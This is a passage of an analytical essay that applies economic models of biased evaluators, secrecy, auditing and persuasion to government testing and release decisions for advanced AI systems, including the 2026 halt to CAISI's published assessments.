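So far an unsafe release has been only one and a half times as bad as holding back a safe system. For systems that might help someone build a weapon, the ratio could be much higher. The next table raises *Ca* and keeps *Cn* at 1 − *Ca*. It also raises *B* by the same amount as *Ca*, so the government still wants to release any system with at least a 45% chance of being safe and still chooses a bias of 6%. The last three columns give the public's loss per 10,000 systems.

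| *Ca* | Harm of an unsafe release relative to holding back a safe system | Largest bias at which the public trusts a wholly favourable report | Honest agency, defiant government | Slanted agency, cautious government | Honest agency, cautious government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 times | 0.71 | 1,160 | 866 | 840 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 times | 0.48 | 1,320 | 726 | 680 |
| 0.8 | 4 times | 0.29 | 1,480 | 587 | 520 |
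| 0.9 | 9 times | 0.09 | 1,640 | 447 | 360 |

A cautious government benefits the public much more when unsafe releases are very harmful. The slant saves almost 1,200 per 10,000 systems in the bottom row, four times as much as in the top row. At first sight, this strengthens the case for a slanted agency in the most dangerous fields.

The third column shows the opposite result. When *Ca* is 0.9, the public accepts a release only if it is at least 90% sure that the system is safe. Two honest favourable findings make it 94% sure, which leaves very little room for doubt about the agency. If the agency falsifies more than about 9% of its unfavourable findings, the public protests against every release. The government's preferred bias stays below that limit only if *B* is less than about 0.47, and the two sides disagree about mixed reports only if *B* is above 0.40. Proposition 2 does not cover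 governments whose preferred bias would exceed the limit.

The government in the bottom row is also extreme. It would release a system with a 45% chance of being safe, although the public wants 90%. A public that knew this would have good reason to take the decision away from the government, but the model doesn't include that option.

### Protests that succeed more often

Patacconi and Vikander say that a slanted agency is more likely to help the public when protests are more likely to block policies. According to Proposition 2, the slant helps over a larger region of *B* and *E* as *p*, the chance that a protest succeeds, increases. The 2013 version of their paper treats protest only as a cost to the government and doesn't include this claim.

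The end of the proof supports only part of it. It shows that the lower limit on *E* falls as *p* rises, but the region also has a ceiling on *B*, and the proof doesn't say what happens to the ceiling. The public's gain from the slant, in its general form, is:

*R*[*c* + (1 − *p* − *q*)(*Ca* − ½)] − ½*q*²*V*(*Ca* − σ₋)

For a given cost of protest (*c*) and a given bias, this falls as *p* rises, because when protests often succeed, the public can stop unwanted releases itself and has less need of a cautious government. With *B* at 0.15 and *c* at 0, the public's loss with an honest agency and a defiant government falls from 1,160 to 1,000 when half of the protests succeed. When more than about 92% succeed, the loss falls below 866, and the public does better with an honest agency even if the government defies it every time.

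If protest is free, the upper limit on *B* drops from about 0.285 when protests almost never succeed to 0.241 when half of them succeed. The range of *E* widens at each value of *B*, but the region as a whole shrinks by about a fifth, and it disappears as *p* approaches 1. This contradicts the article's claim, including its statement that a chart based on free and mostly unsuccessful protests understates how often manipulation helps.

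The claim is stronger if protesting lowers the public's payoff, since an honest agency then leads to protests that impose this loss. Suppose that a protest lowers the public's payoff by 0.04, a loss the public would think worth accepting after a mixed report only if *p* were above 0.40. Raising *p* from 0.41 to 0.50 then enlarges the region by about 5%. The article is right that a larger loss from protest, with everything else held fixed, raises the ceiling on *B*.

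### A binding rule instead of a slant

If the problem is that the government acts on mixed reports, the obvious remedy is a law that lets it release a system only if both findings are favourable. The table compares the public's loss per 10,000 systems with and without this rule, again with *B* at 0.15, *Ca* at 0.6 and free protests that almost never succeed.

| Public pressure (*E*) | No rule, honest agency | No rule, agency controlled by the government | Rule, agency controlled by the government | Rule, honest agency |
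|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1,160 | 1,160 | 866 | 840 |
| 0.049 | 1,160 | 866 | 866 | 840 |
| 0.10 | 840 | 866 | 866 | 840 |

Combining a rule with an honest agency works at every level of pressure and is never worse than any other arrangement, so there is no case against independence once the rule is in place. The rule isn't enough without independence, because a government that controlled the agency would still choose the same 6% slant.

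Patacconi and Vikander don't discuss a rule of this kind. They do dismiss the idea of a public that punishes every release as "simply not credible", and a defender of their result could argue that the rule isn't credible either, because after a mixed report the government would want to break it, amend it or reinterpret the findings as favourable. If the government could easily do any of these, the rule would not constrain it.

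The reply has some force, but it does least to support a slanted agency in the cases where that support matters. The government gains *B* − *Ca* + ½ − *E* by breaking the rule after an honest mixed report. In the range where the slant benefits the public, this gain is at most 0.0015 when *B* is 0.15. A very small additional penalty, such as the embarrassment of explaining to the legislature why it broke the law, would make the government comply. When *B* is 0.25, the penalty would have to be as high as about 0.018, which is still only about a seventh of the pressure the government already faces. The rule is hardest to enforce when public pressure is weak, but the government doesn't slant the evidence under weak pressure, so a controlled agency offers no protection there either.

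Independence is a promise that a government may want to break. Patacconi and Vikander assume that a society can make that promise binding when it writes its basic rules. Their examples are the Federal Trade Commission and the Bank of England, whose heads the government can dismiss only for certain causes. A society that can protect an agency's head could presumably also restrict releases. But such promises may last for reasons other than legal design. *Biased politicians and independent agencies* (2021) uses a formal model and concludes that agencies keep their independence more because of informational problems than because of institutional design. Politicians who expect to be punished for any reform may leave an agency alone, and the same fear could keep a release rule in place.

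Writing the rule is a more practical difficulty. In the model, requiring both findings to be favourable happens to match what the public wants. With more tests, requiring a perfect record soon becomes too strict. If each finding is correct 80% of the time, a safe system has a 64% chance of passing two independent tests but only an 11% chance of passing ten. A sensible rule would have to specify which failures to allow before anybody had seen the systems it would apply to. A government that couldn't slant the tests might then try to influence the pass mark.

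## Publishing or withholding the evaluator's findings

In Patacconi and Vikander's model, the government slants the evidence only because the public will read it. Keeping the evidence secret would therefore be another way, besides independence, to prevent this. Officials sometimes defend secrecy on similar grounds. Patacconi and Vikander quote the Butler Report, from the 2004 British inquiry into intelligence on Iraq's weapons, which described a "real dilemma" between giving the public an authoritative account and protecting the objectivity of the committee that assesses intelligence.

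### What secrecy does to evidence and decisions

Under secrecy, the government commits to disclosing neither the report nor the agency's bias. A biased report can't persuade a public that never sees it, so bias would only mislead the government. According to Proposition 3, the government therefore keeps the agency unbiased, however much it wants the policy.

The drawback of this honesty is that the public can no longer discipline the government. The public sees that the government has released a system but not why, so it can't aim its protests at releases that followed a mixed report. In the running example, 3,400 systems in 10,000 receive two favourable findings and 3,200 receive a mixed report. If the government releases both groups, about 73% of the released systems are safe. The public accepts any release that is at least 60% likely to be safe, so it accepts them all, including those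 it would have opposed had it seen the evidence. Any government with a private benefit (*B*) above 0.10 therefore releases both groups, and the public loses 1,160 per 10,000 systems instead of the 840 it would lose if it could discipline the government.

A public with more to fear from an unsafe release is less trusting. If *Ca* is 0.8, it wants a probability of safety of at least 80%, so 73% isn't enough. A government under weak pressure still releases both groups and faces a protest every time, even when both findings were favourable.

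Under stronger pressure, neither side can settle on a fixed policy. If the government always released systems with mixed reports, the public would always protest, and the government would prefer to withhold them. If it never released them, the public would never protest, and the government would prefer to release them. In the only stable outcome, both sides choose at random. In this example, the government releases half of the systems with mixed reports, which brings the share of safe systems among all releases to exactly 80% and leaves the public indifferent between accepting and protesting. With *B* at 0.35 and public pressure (*E*) at 0.10, the public protests against half of all releases.

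The evaluation body then has no value to the public, which loses 1,000 per 10,000 systems, the same as if the government released nothing. With an honest, published report, the public would lose 520.

### The four combinations

A society writing its basic rules can make the agency independent or leave it under the government's control, and it can require publication or secrecy. The table gives the public's loss per 10,000 systems under each combination, with *Ca* back at 0.6 and free protests that almost never succeed. There is only one column for secrecy because the evidence is then honest whether or not the agency is independent.

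| Private benefit (*B*) | Public pressure (*E*) | Published, independent | Published, controlled | Withheld, independent or controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.03 | 1,160 | 1,160 | 1,160 |
| 0.15 | 0.049 | 1,160 | 866 | 1,160 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 840 | 866 | 1,160 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 840 | 1,245 | 1,160 |

According to Proposition 4, the public does better with publication than with secrecy if the agency is independent. "Never worse" would be more exact, because the two tie in the first two rows, where the government defies the protesters and almost always gets its way. If protests sometimes succeeded, publication would be better in those rows too, since people would know which releases to protest against.

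Under Proposition 5, the best combination always includes publication. Secrecy's only advantage is that it produces honest evidence, and independence does that without withholding the findings. Whether the agency should be independent depends on *B* and *E*, so the proposition leaves that open.

The case against secrecy therefore depends on being able to make the agency independent, as Patacconi and Vikander acknowledge in a footnote. In the last row, a society that can't protect its agency loses 1,245 if it requires publication and 1,160 if it allows secrecy. With these costs, secrecy is better once *B* passes about 0.285, provided the pressure is strong enough to make the government slant a published report.

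This exception doesn't apply to very dangerous systems. When *Ca* is 0.8 and pressure is strong, keeping the findings secret leaves the public no better off than a ban on all releases. Publishing a slanted report is still better for the public than a ban, as long as the public has reason to trust a wholly favourable report.

### Hidden bias and hidden reports

Patacconi and Vikander also sketch what happens when the public sees the report but not the bias, or the bias but not the report.

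If the report is public but the bias is hidden, the outcome is the same as under full transparency. The public knows what the government gains from the policy, so it can work out that a government with *B* at 0.15 will choose a bias of about 6%. The government can't do better by secretly choosing another figure, because 6% is its best choice given how the public responds. Real citizens may misjudge *B*, but this hardly matters in the running example, where they would accept a wholly favourable report at any bias up to 71%. When *Ca* is 0.9, the limit is only 9%, and a public that underestimates the bias may accept releases it should oppose.

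If the report is hidden but the evaluator's bias is known, the government may also appoint an agency head with a reputation for enthusiasm to convince the public that it won't go ahead with a release after a mixed report. This can work because a mixed report from such a person is weak evidence for release. In the earlier case where the public protested against half of all releases (*Ca* at 0.8 and *B* at 0.35), a known bias just above 6% makes the government hold back after every mixed report. The public can then accept the remaining releases, and its loss falls from 1,000 to about 587. The government also gains, because the protests stop. Neither would gain if the public were already willing to accept unexplained releases.

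### Why silence should reveal bad news

Most governments can choose which reports to publish. Patacconi and Vikander argue that this freedom makes little difference, because a government that can withhold reports will end up revealing everything. They rely on the "unravelling" argument, which the economist Paul Milgrom set out in 1981.

Suppose a test gives a score from 1 to 5, all scores are equally likely, and a minister wants the public to believe the score is high.

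1. If the public learned nothing from silence, it would assume an average score of 3. A minister with a 4 or a 5 would gain by publishing it.
2. The public then knows that a silent minister has a 1, a 2 or a 3, for an average of 2. A minister with a 3 now gains by publishing.
3. Silence now means a 1 or a 2, so a minister with a 2 publishes too.
4. Only a minister with a 1 is left, and everyone can work out what silence means.

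If the evaluator has two findings and both are favourable, the government publishes both and wins public support. If it publishes only one, or neither, people infer that whatever it withheld is unfavourable.

This reasoning holds only if the public knows that a report exists and the minister cannot invent a score. Publication must also be harmless, so that nobody has an innocent reason to withhold the report, and the public must be able to easily punish a minister who does.

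The last condition fails in the model of freedom-of-information laws in *Bias and Negligence with Freedom of Information* (Argenziano and Weeds, 2018). An official decides whether to adopt a policy whose merit is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the public wants the policy only if the number is above 0.5. The official gains privately from going ahead and can spend resources to learn the number first. If he doesn't disclose what he knows, a monitor, such as a journalist, can spend resources to investigate. Because investigating takes resources, the monitor won't always do it, so some officials with bad news can stay silent.

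Suppose the official's private gain is 0.2. Without a monitor, he goes ahead whenever the merit is above 0.4. The information is worth 0.16 to him, but it would be worth 0.25 to a decision-maker who cared only about the public. When a monitor threatens to punish self-interested decisions, the official can do less with the information, so he values it even less and may not acquire it. Argenziano and Weeds call this failure to acquire information negligence, and they find that cheaper investigations can increase it without reducing bias.

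In Patacconi and Vikander's model, by contrast, the agency always writes its report, so publication can't discourage testing. If governments can choose how much to test, a duty to publish could lead them to test less, leaving less to publish. Argenziano and Weeds find that harsher punishment for negligence, up to the ideal level, always reduces negligence, which suggests pairing a duty to publish with a duty to test.

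Two studies examined the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, whose transcripts became public in 1993. Both found that members dissented less from the chairman's proposals afterwards, and one also found that inexperienced members gathered more information between meetings. Publication may therefore make officials less candid but better prepared.

### The halt to CAISI's public reports

The US government stopped publishing its own AI assessments in June 2026. Officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to halt publication while the administration carried out the President's executive order of 2 June, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times. CAISI continued to test models internally. Although the official reason was the new order, some officials took the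 halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations.

The order tells the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models, according to a letter of 26 June from the Office of Senator Budd (2026). The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Ted Budd, a Republican, supported the order's security aims but asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He pointed out that CAISI's published findings on security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

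Two more letters followed in August. Five Democratic senators asked how the administration decides to limit access to advanced models and complained of a "black-box" process (MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*). Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked why CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. His complaint concerns only that kind of finding, so CAISI may not have stopped publishing others.

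The rules for testing are secret too. The White House finished its voluntary framework around the start of August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the text (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October the government replied that all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework, were exempt from disclosure. The records total 60 pages (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*). A White House spokesperson had earlier said that the policy for unclassified material was not "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (TechRadar, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*). In early November CAISI was still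 not publishing its research (Associated Press, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*).

Of the four combinations, this is closest to a controlled agency whose reports the government withholds. The loss of discipline fits this case well. Transformer reports that the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approved it. At the time, CAISI had orders not to publish its assessments, so the public could see the decision but couldn't judge whether CAISI's evidence was strong or mixed.

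The model's reassurance about honest evidence is harder to apply because it depends on the government being a single decision-maker with no reason to deceive itself, and this administration was divided. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to give security more weight. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment. An official in such a dispute might want to slant even a secret report, because the colleagues he needs to persuade will read it.

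The government in the model also commits to secrecy in advance, whereas the June halt was an instruction that officials could lift for a report that suited them. The unravelling argument would normally apply in that case, but the public doesn't know which reports exist, so it can't infer much from the absence of one that CAISI may never have written. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May, including some of unreleased systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

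### When publication does harm

The best objection to Propositions 4 and 5 is that the model assumes publication does no harm. A report on a nuclear power plant is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, but an evaluation might reveal which AI model is best at breaking into computers, or which wording gets past its safeguards. The DeepSeek findings show the difficulty, because a warning about a security flaw also helps attackers find it.

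The model can be used to estimate how large this harm would have to be to outweigh the benefit of publication. With *Ca* at 0.6, an independent agency and strong public pressure, publication reduces the public's losses by 320 per 10,000 systems compared with secrecy, or 0.032 per system tested. An unsafe release causes a loss of 0.6, so secrecy would be better if publication led to harm of that size more often than about once in every 19 reports. If a leaked method could do ten times as much harm as an ordinary unsafe release, the threshold would be about once in 190 reports. Where the government ignores protests and nearly always gets its way, publication brings the public almost no benefit, so even slight harm would make secrecy better.

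Security concerns also weaken the unravelling argument, because they give a government an innocent reason for silence. If it really must withhold some of its wholly favourable reports, perhaps because they would reveal how the tests work, it can withhold every mixed report and give the same explanation. In the running example, once the government has to withhold more than about 28% of its wholly favourable reports, a public that knows this figure will accept unexplained releases, so the government can hide all of its mixed reports.

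### Partial publication and disclosure to a legislature

In the model, the public needs to know only whether each finding was favourable to discipline a government. An agency could therefore publish the result of each test and keep the prompts, methods and descriptions of weaknesses secret. This would answer much of the security objection, but not all of it, because an attacker can still learn from the results alone which AI model is worth stealing.

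The summary must not be too coarse. If the agency publishes only an overall pass, and officials grant that pass to systems with mixed findings, the public learns no more than it would under secrecy. Whoever writes the summary can also slant it, even if the tests were conducted honestly. An independent agency would therefore need control over its published summary as well as its tests. Delaying publication until the developer has fixed a weakness reduces the danger, but a delayed report disciplines the government only if people still care enough to protest when it appears.

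In Britain, AI companies publish some of the evaluator's findings. OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI, according to Transformer. A developer can fix a weakness before describing it publicly, but it also decides what to include. Readers can't tell whether CAISI found nothing, didn't share its findings with the company, or shared findings that the company left out.

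Disclosing the findings to a legislature exposes the details to fewer people than publishing them does. The five senators asked for an unclassified reply "with a classified annex if necessary", and an evaluation body could report in the same form. A committee that reads the full findings could discipline the government if the committee wants what the public wants and can penalize defiance, for instance through hearings or budget cuts. With *B* at 0.15, the committee, like the public, would have to be able to impose a loss of more than 0.05. A committee run by the government's own party may share its enthusiasm for release or be unwilling to impose any loss.

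Giving the report to a committee with real power also restores the government's motive for slanting it, because the government needs to persuade the committee. The agency therefore needs the same protection from political influence as it would if it published its findings.

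## How the chance of tampering can lead to stricter tests

In Patacconi and Vikander's model, the government can slant the findings but can't change the test. In practice, a developer or ministry that wants a release may also help choose the test, and it has no reason to choose a demanding one if a lenient one is enough for release.

When people trust that a reported pass is real, a pass on a fairly weak test can be enough to persuade them. If they suspect that some passes are fake, a pass on that test no longer persuades them, so the designer has to offer a stricter one. The chance of tampering can therefore improve the evidence itself, whereas the moderating effect only changes how a government interprets evidence of a given quality.

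### Full trust and no trust

Two well-known theories describe the extremes. Both have a sender, who wants to influence a decision, and a receiver, who makes it. In Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011, the sender designs a test in public and must report whatever it shows. The receiver knows how the test works and updates her beliefs correctly, so the sender can't deceive her, but he decides how much the test reveals. His only other constraint is that her possible beliefs after the test must average out to her belief before it. If she starts at 50%, a test can leave her at 75% half the time and at 25% the other half, but it can't leave her at 75% every time.

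In cheap talk, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled in 1982, a sender privately learns the truth and then tells a receiver whatever suits him. If the sender wants the same decision regardless of the truth, the receiver usually has no reason to listen. If their interests partly coincide, some information gets through, and more gets through the closer their interests are.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models a sender who announces how an institution will produce a report. With probability χ, the institution's credibility, it delivers the report as announced. Otherwise the sender learns the truth and replaces the report with a message of his choice. The receiver can't tell whether the message she sees is the original report or the sender's replacement. The model connects the two theories because it is Bayesian persuasion when χ is 1 and cheap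 talk when χ is 0.

### A central bank under pressure

Their main example is a head of state who wants a firm to invest as much as possible in her country. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. In a good economy, the firm earns 1 from a large investment and 3/4 from a small one. In a bad economy, it loses 1 on a large investment and 1/4 on a small one. The firm therefore makes a large investment if it thinks the chance of a good economy is at least 75%, a small one if it thinks the chance is between 25% and 75%, and none if it thinks the chance is lower. With no further information, it makes a small investment and expects a profit of 1/4.

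The leader commissions a report from the central bank to persuade the firm to invest more, and she specifies the data, methods and assumptions. A large investment is worth 2 to her and a small one is worth 1.

Suppose first that the bank is fully credible (χ = 1). The leader's best report is favourable three-quarters of the time if the economy is good and one-quarter of the time if it is bad. A favourable report raises the firm's belief that the economy is good to 75%, so it invests 2. An unfavourable report lowers that belief to 25%, and the firm is still willing to invest 1. The average investment is 1.5. The firm expects to earn 1/2 after a favourable report and nothing after an unfavourable one, for an average of 1/4, the same as it would have earned with no report.

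Now suppose that χ is 2/3. If the leader commissioned the same report, she would send a favourable message whenever she could interfere. The firm would then receive a favourable message five-sixths of the time when the economy is good and half the time when it is bad. Such a message would raise the firm's belief that the economy is good only to 62.5%, which isn't enough for a large investment.

She solves this by asking the bank for a fully revealing report, one that is favourable if and only if the economy is good. When the economy is bad, the firm now gets a favourable message only if she interferes, which happens a third of the time. A favourable message raises the firm's belief that the economy is good to 1/(1 + 1/3), or exactly 75%, and it invests 2. After an unfavourable message, the firm is certain that the economy is bad and invests nothing. The firm sees a favourable message two-thirds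 of the time and expects to earn 1/2 after each one, so its average profit rises to 1/3. The average investment falls to 4/3.

If χ is even slightly below 2/3, this solution fails. A favourable message from a fully revealing report then raises the firm's belief only to 1/(2 − χ), which is less than 75%, so no report can persuade the firm to make a large investment. The leader does best by telling the firm nothing and accepting a small investment, and the firm's profit drops back to 1/4.

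The full range looks like this:

| Credibility (χ) | Firm ends up certain that the economy is bad | Firm ends up at 25% | Firm ends up at 75% | Average investment | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 | never | 50% of the time | 50% | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 20% | 20% | 60% | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| 2/3 | 33% | never | 67% | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| below 2/3 | never | never (stays at 50%) | never | 1.00 | 0.25 |

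The firm gains only when χ is at least 2/3 and below 3/4. Within that range its profit is 1 − χ, which is highest at χ = 2/3, the edge of the collapse. Someone trying to help the firm would need to know the bank's credibility very precisely to aim safely for that point.

### When less credibility helps the receiver

Lipnowski and colleagues call the receiver's gain "productive mistrust". They prove that it occurs at some starting beliefs and levels of credibility whenever a fully trusted sender would hide useful bad news and the receiver is never exactly indifferent among too many options. In the example, a fully trusted bank never tells the firm for certain that the economy is bad. A less trusted leader has to reveal some of that bad news to make her good news believable.

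The condition fails when the receiver has only two options, such as releasing a system or holding it back. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 systems are safe and a government releases a system only if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. A fully trusted designer who wants as many releases as possible would pass all 300 safe systems and 300 of the 700 unsafe ones, so the test's false-pass rate (α) would be 3/7, or about 43%. Any system that failed would certainly be unsafe, so the designer would have no bad news left to hide.

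If credibility falls to 0.8, the designer has to cut the test's false-pass rate to 2/7. But he also replaces a fifth of the reports with passes, which brings the overall rate back to 3/7, so the government learns exactly what it learned before, despite the stricter test. The government can gain here only if there is a third option. A phased release, in which a few trusted users get a system first, might be one.

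The receiver also has to know the credibility χ. If the firm believes that χ is 2/3 and invests accordingly, its true average profit is χ/2. If χ is actually 0.4, that profit is 0.20, less than the firm would have earned by ignoring the bank. The leader must also have a perfect test to offer. If the best test gave a favourable result for 5% of bad economies, the collapse would come at a credibility of about 0.70 instead of 0.67, leaving an even smaller range in which the firm could gain.

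A fall in credibility never helps the leader, and Lipnowski and colleagues show that sudden collapses in the sender's payoff are common. For any sender who can benefit from persuasion, there is some starting belief and some level of credibility at which a tiny loss of trust causes such a collapse. Collapses rarely happen near full credibility, however, so a slight doubt about a well-trusted institution usually does the sender little harm.

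### Why perfect auditing can be worthless

*Organizing data analytics* (Alonso and Câmara, 2024) shows how a decision-maker with only two options can benefit from the possibility of tampering. In its example, a business manager has invented a product and an executive must decide whether to adopt it. The manager wants approval whether or not the product is good. He designs the test, sees the result and reports it, and he can report a false result at some loss to himself, which varies from case to case. The executive can audit his report. With probability λ the audit succeeds and shows her the true test result, but it reveals nothing more about the product.

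Perfect auditing (λ = 1) rules out tampering, so the designer is fully trusted. Applied to the 1,000 systems above, this means that he chooses the false-pass rate of 3/7. In general, if *m* is the prior probability that a system is safe and *t* is the belief the decision-maker requires, the rate is:

α = [*m*/(1 − *m*)] × [(1 − *t*)/*t*]

With *m* = 0.3 and *t* = 0.5, the decision-maker releases 600 systems, of which 300 are unsafe. If a safe release counts as 1, an unsafe release as 0 and a system held back as 0.5, her average payoff is (300 + 400 × 0.5)/1,000, or 0.50. She would get the same payoff by holding back every system without testing any.

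Suppose instead that audits only sometimes succeed, and that the reporter can tamper freely in 3/7 of cases, while in the rest tampering is not worthwhile. The designer can compare two tests.

1. With the lenient test, half of the systems that really pass are safe. If the decision-maker also accepted passes that she couldn't audit, the reporter would add fake ones, and fewer than half of the unaudited passes would be safe. She therefore rejects them all. The designer gets a release only when an audit confirms a pass, which happens 600 × λ times.
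2. With a perfect test, 300 systems really pass. The reporter fakes up to 300 more passes (3/7 of the 700 failures), so half of the unaudited passes are safe and the decision-maker accepts them. The designer gets 300 × λ releases from audited reports and 600 × (1 − λ) from unaudited ones.

When λ is 2/3, both tests give the designer 400 releases. If audits succeed less often, he prefers the perfect test. The decision-maker wants to audit as much as she can without making him prefer the lenient test, so the best rate is 2/3. Alonso and Câmara give the general formula as 1/(2 − *t*).

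At that rate, she releases all 300 safe systems and only the 100 unsafe ones that the reporter faked and she failed to audit. Her average payoff rises from 0.50 to 0.60. The following table uses their formulas to show the results at other rates, assuming tampering costs are always set to maximize the decision-maker's payoff.

| Share of audits that succeed (λ) | False-pass rate of the test the designer chooses | Decision-maker's average payoff |
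|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.575 |
| 67% | 0 | 0.600 |
| 80% | 21% | 0.560 |
| 90% | 33% | 0.530 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.500 |

The gain comes from the audits, because here the decision-maker sees the real results two-thirds of the time. In the last section's two-option case, the government never saw the real results of the stricter test, so tampering cancelled the whole improvement.

She has to promise not to audit too much, and that promise is hard to keep. Once the designer has chosen a perfect test, she would like to audit every report, which would raise her payoff to 0.65. But a designer who expects this goes back to the lenient test. She therefore has to fix the auditing budget in advance and keep to it, even when she could easily afford another auditor. Most officials would find this decision uncomfortable to explain to a parliamentary committee after an accident.

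Alonso and Câmara suggest carrying out the policy with two audits. An internal audit corrects tampered reports with a fixed probability (4/7 with these numbers), and an external audit then succeeds two-thirds of the time. The decision-maker must not learn what the internal audit found, because she would then know which passes were real, and the designer would again choose the lenient test.

The result also depends on the number of options. When Alonso and Câmara add a third option, less auditing sometimes leads the designer to choose a less informative test. They find that the decision-maker can restore the original result by ruling out the middle option in advance. In the central-bank example, by contrast, the firm gains only because it has a middle option. An institution would need to know which model it resembled before drawing practical lessons from either.

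### Separating design from reporting

In Alonso and Câmara's model, having different people design the test and report its results also leads to stricter tests, even if both people are equally keen on approval. A strict test produces more failures, so the reporter is tempted to tamper more often, and tampering is a burden on the reporter each time. A person who does both jobs anticipates this and chooses a more lenient test, whereas a designer who leaves the reporting to somebody else doesn't bear that burden and can concentrate on making a pass convincing.

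Suppose the cost of tampering is equally likely to be anything from zero to the full value of an approval, and 60% of audits succeed. With the same prior and required belief as before, a person who does both jobs chooses a false-pass rate of about 23%, while a separate designer chooses about 10%. With the separate designer, the decision-maker's gain from the evidence rises from 0.042 to 0.070 per system.

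Separation makes no difference if the decision-maker can shape the costs of tampering perfectly. Under the ideal policy described above, tampering either has no cost or costs too much to be worthwhile, so nobody incurs a cost and a person doing both jobs has none to avoid. Separation is therefore most useful to organisations that control tampering only roughly, which is presumably most of them. Separate designers still choose stricter tests if the reporter incurs the cost only when an audit catches him.

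The second person's preferences can matter a good deal in other settings. *Mediated Persuasion* (Kosenko, 2020) models a go-between who can blur the results of the sender's test but can't add information. The sender never benefits from having a go-between, though the receiver sometimes does if the go-between wants to reveal more than the sender does but less than everything. But in many simple cases nobody gains, and if the sender's and go-between's preferences are too far apart, no information gets through.

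Kosenko suggests credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis as a rough illustration. The banks chose which mortgages went into each product, and the rating agencies relied on the information the banks supplied. Of 30 products underwritten by Merrill Lynch that received the top rating in 2007, 27 had fallen to "junk" by 2008. He proposes making the agencies run their own tests.

### Students and an urn

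Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested how people respond to different levels of credibility. The design and figures here come from the 2019 version, based on 24 sessions with 384 students at New York University.

The computer drew a ball at random from an urn holding one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour correctly. The sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red, whatever the colour was. Before the draw, the sender publicly chose a reporting plan, such as "say red always if the ball is red, and half the time if it's blue". With a known probability, the plan was binding. Otherwise the sender saw the ball and could secretly change the plan.

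The probability was 20%, 80% or 100%. Senders could lie about the colour in half of the groups, while in the other half they could withhold it but not lie. The experimenters mixed the pairs of strangers after each round, and the analysis used the last 10 of 25 rounds.

Fréchette and colleagues measured information by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that a perfectly rational receiver would make. A score of 1 means that the receiver always learns the colour and 0 that she learns nothing useful. The theory predicts these scores:

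| Chance that the plan is binding | Senders can lie | Senders can only withhold |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A binding plan helps the receiver when senders can lie, because she couldn't otherwise believe anything they say. But it hurts her when they can only withhold information. Without a plan, she can infer from their silence what they are hiding, as in the unravelling argument. A binding plan lets a sender stay silent about some balls of each colour, so she learns less from silence.

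As predicted, when the student senders could lie, they conveyed more information as the chance of a binding plan rose, and when they couldn't lie, they conveyed less. The 80% groups also show how the same people behaved with and without a binding plan. When they could lie, their public plans scored 0.43 and their secret revisions 0.02. When they could only withhold, the scores were 0.83 and 0.99.

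According to the theory, senders in the experiment who can lie should promise to call half of the blue balls red if the plan is sure to bind, but only three-eighths if it binds 80% of the time. This second, stricter plan would score about 0.60 by itself. The students' plans scored only 0.43, so on average their evidence was weaker than the receiver's doubts required.

Fréchette and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to what they call commitment blindness, in which some senders planned as if their plans could never be binding. These senders planned to lie all the time when lying was possible and to reveal everything when it wasn't. So even when every plan was binding, receivers got more information from senders who couldn't lie, though the theory predicts no difference. The researchers see this as a new reason to make misreporting harder, which is nearly the opposite of the lesson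 one might draw from the central bank.

The experiment can't show whether productive mistrust occurs in practice. The receiver had only two possible guesses, and with two guesses the theory doesn't predict that she gains when a sender who can lie becomes less credible. Fréchette and colleagues note that their clear-cut predictions depend on this two-way choice. The experiment also didn't include audits, which produce the gain in Alonso and Câmara's model.

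### Hidden tests and visible pass rates

In all the models above, the receiver can see how the test works. In *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé 2026), the sender tests in secret, and there are limits on what he can claim afterwards. Suppose the prior probability of good news is 25% and the sender can prove only that the probability is now at least 50%. If he promised to make this claim only after a test that raised the probability to 80%, nobody could catch him running a weaker test and making the same claim. The receiver therefore believes only the minimum, 50%. Knowing this, the sender tests just enough to reach 50%.

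The standard of proof determines how thoroughly the sender tests. Escudé finds that the receiver does best if the only claim anyone can verify is that the news is certainly good. All weaker claims are then worthless, so the sender runs a perfect test and reveals what he finds. This happens without any tampering, because the receiver's scepticism is enough to bring it about. But the result requires a free and perfect test. No test can prove with certainty that an advanced AI system is safe, so a receiver who demanded certainty would never get a usable report.

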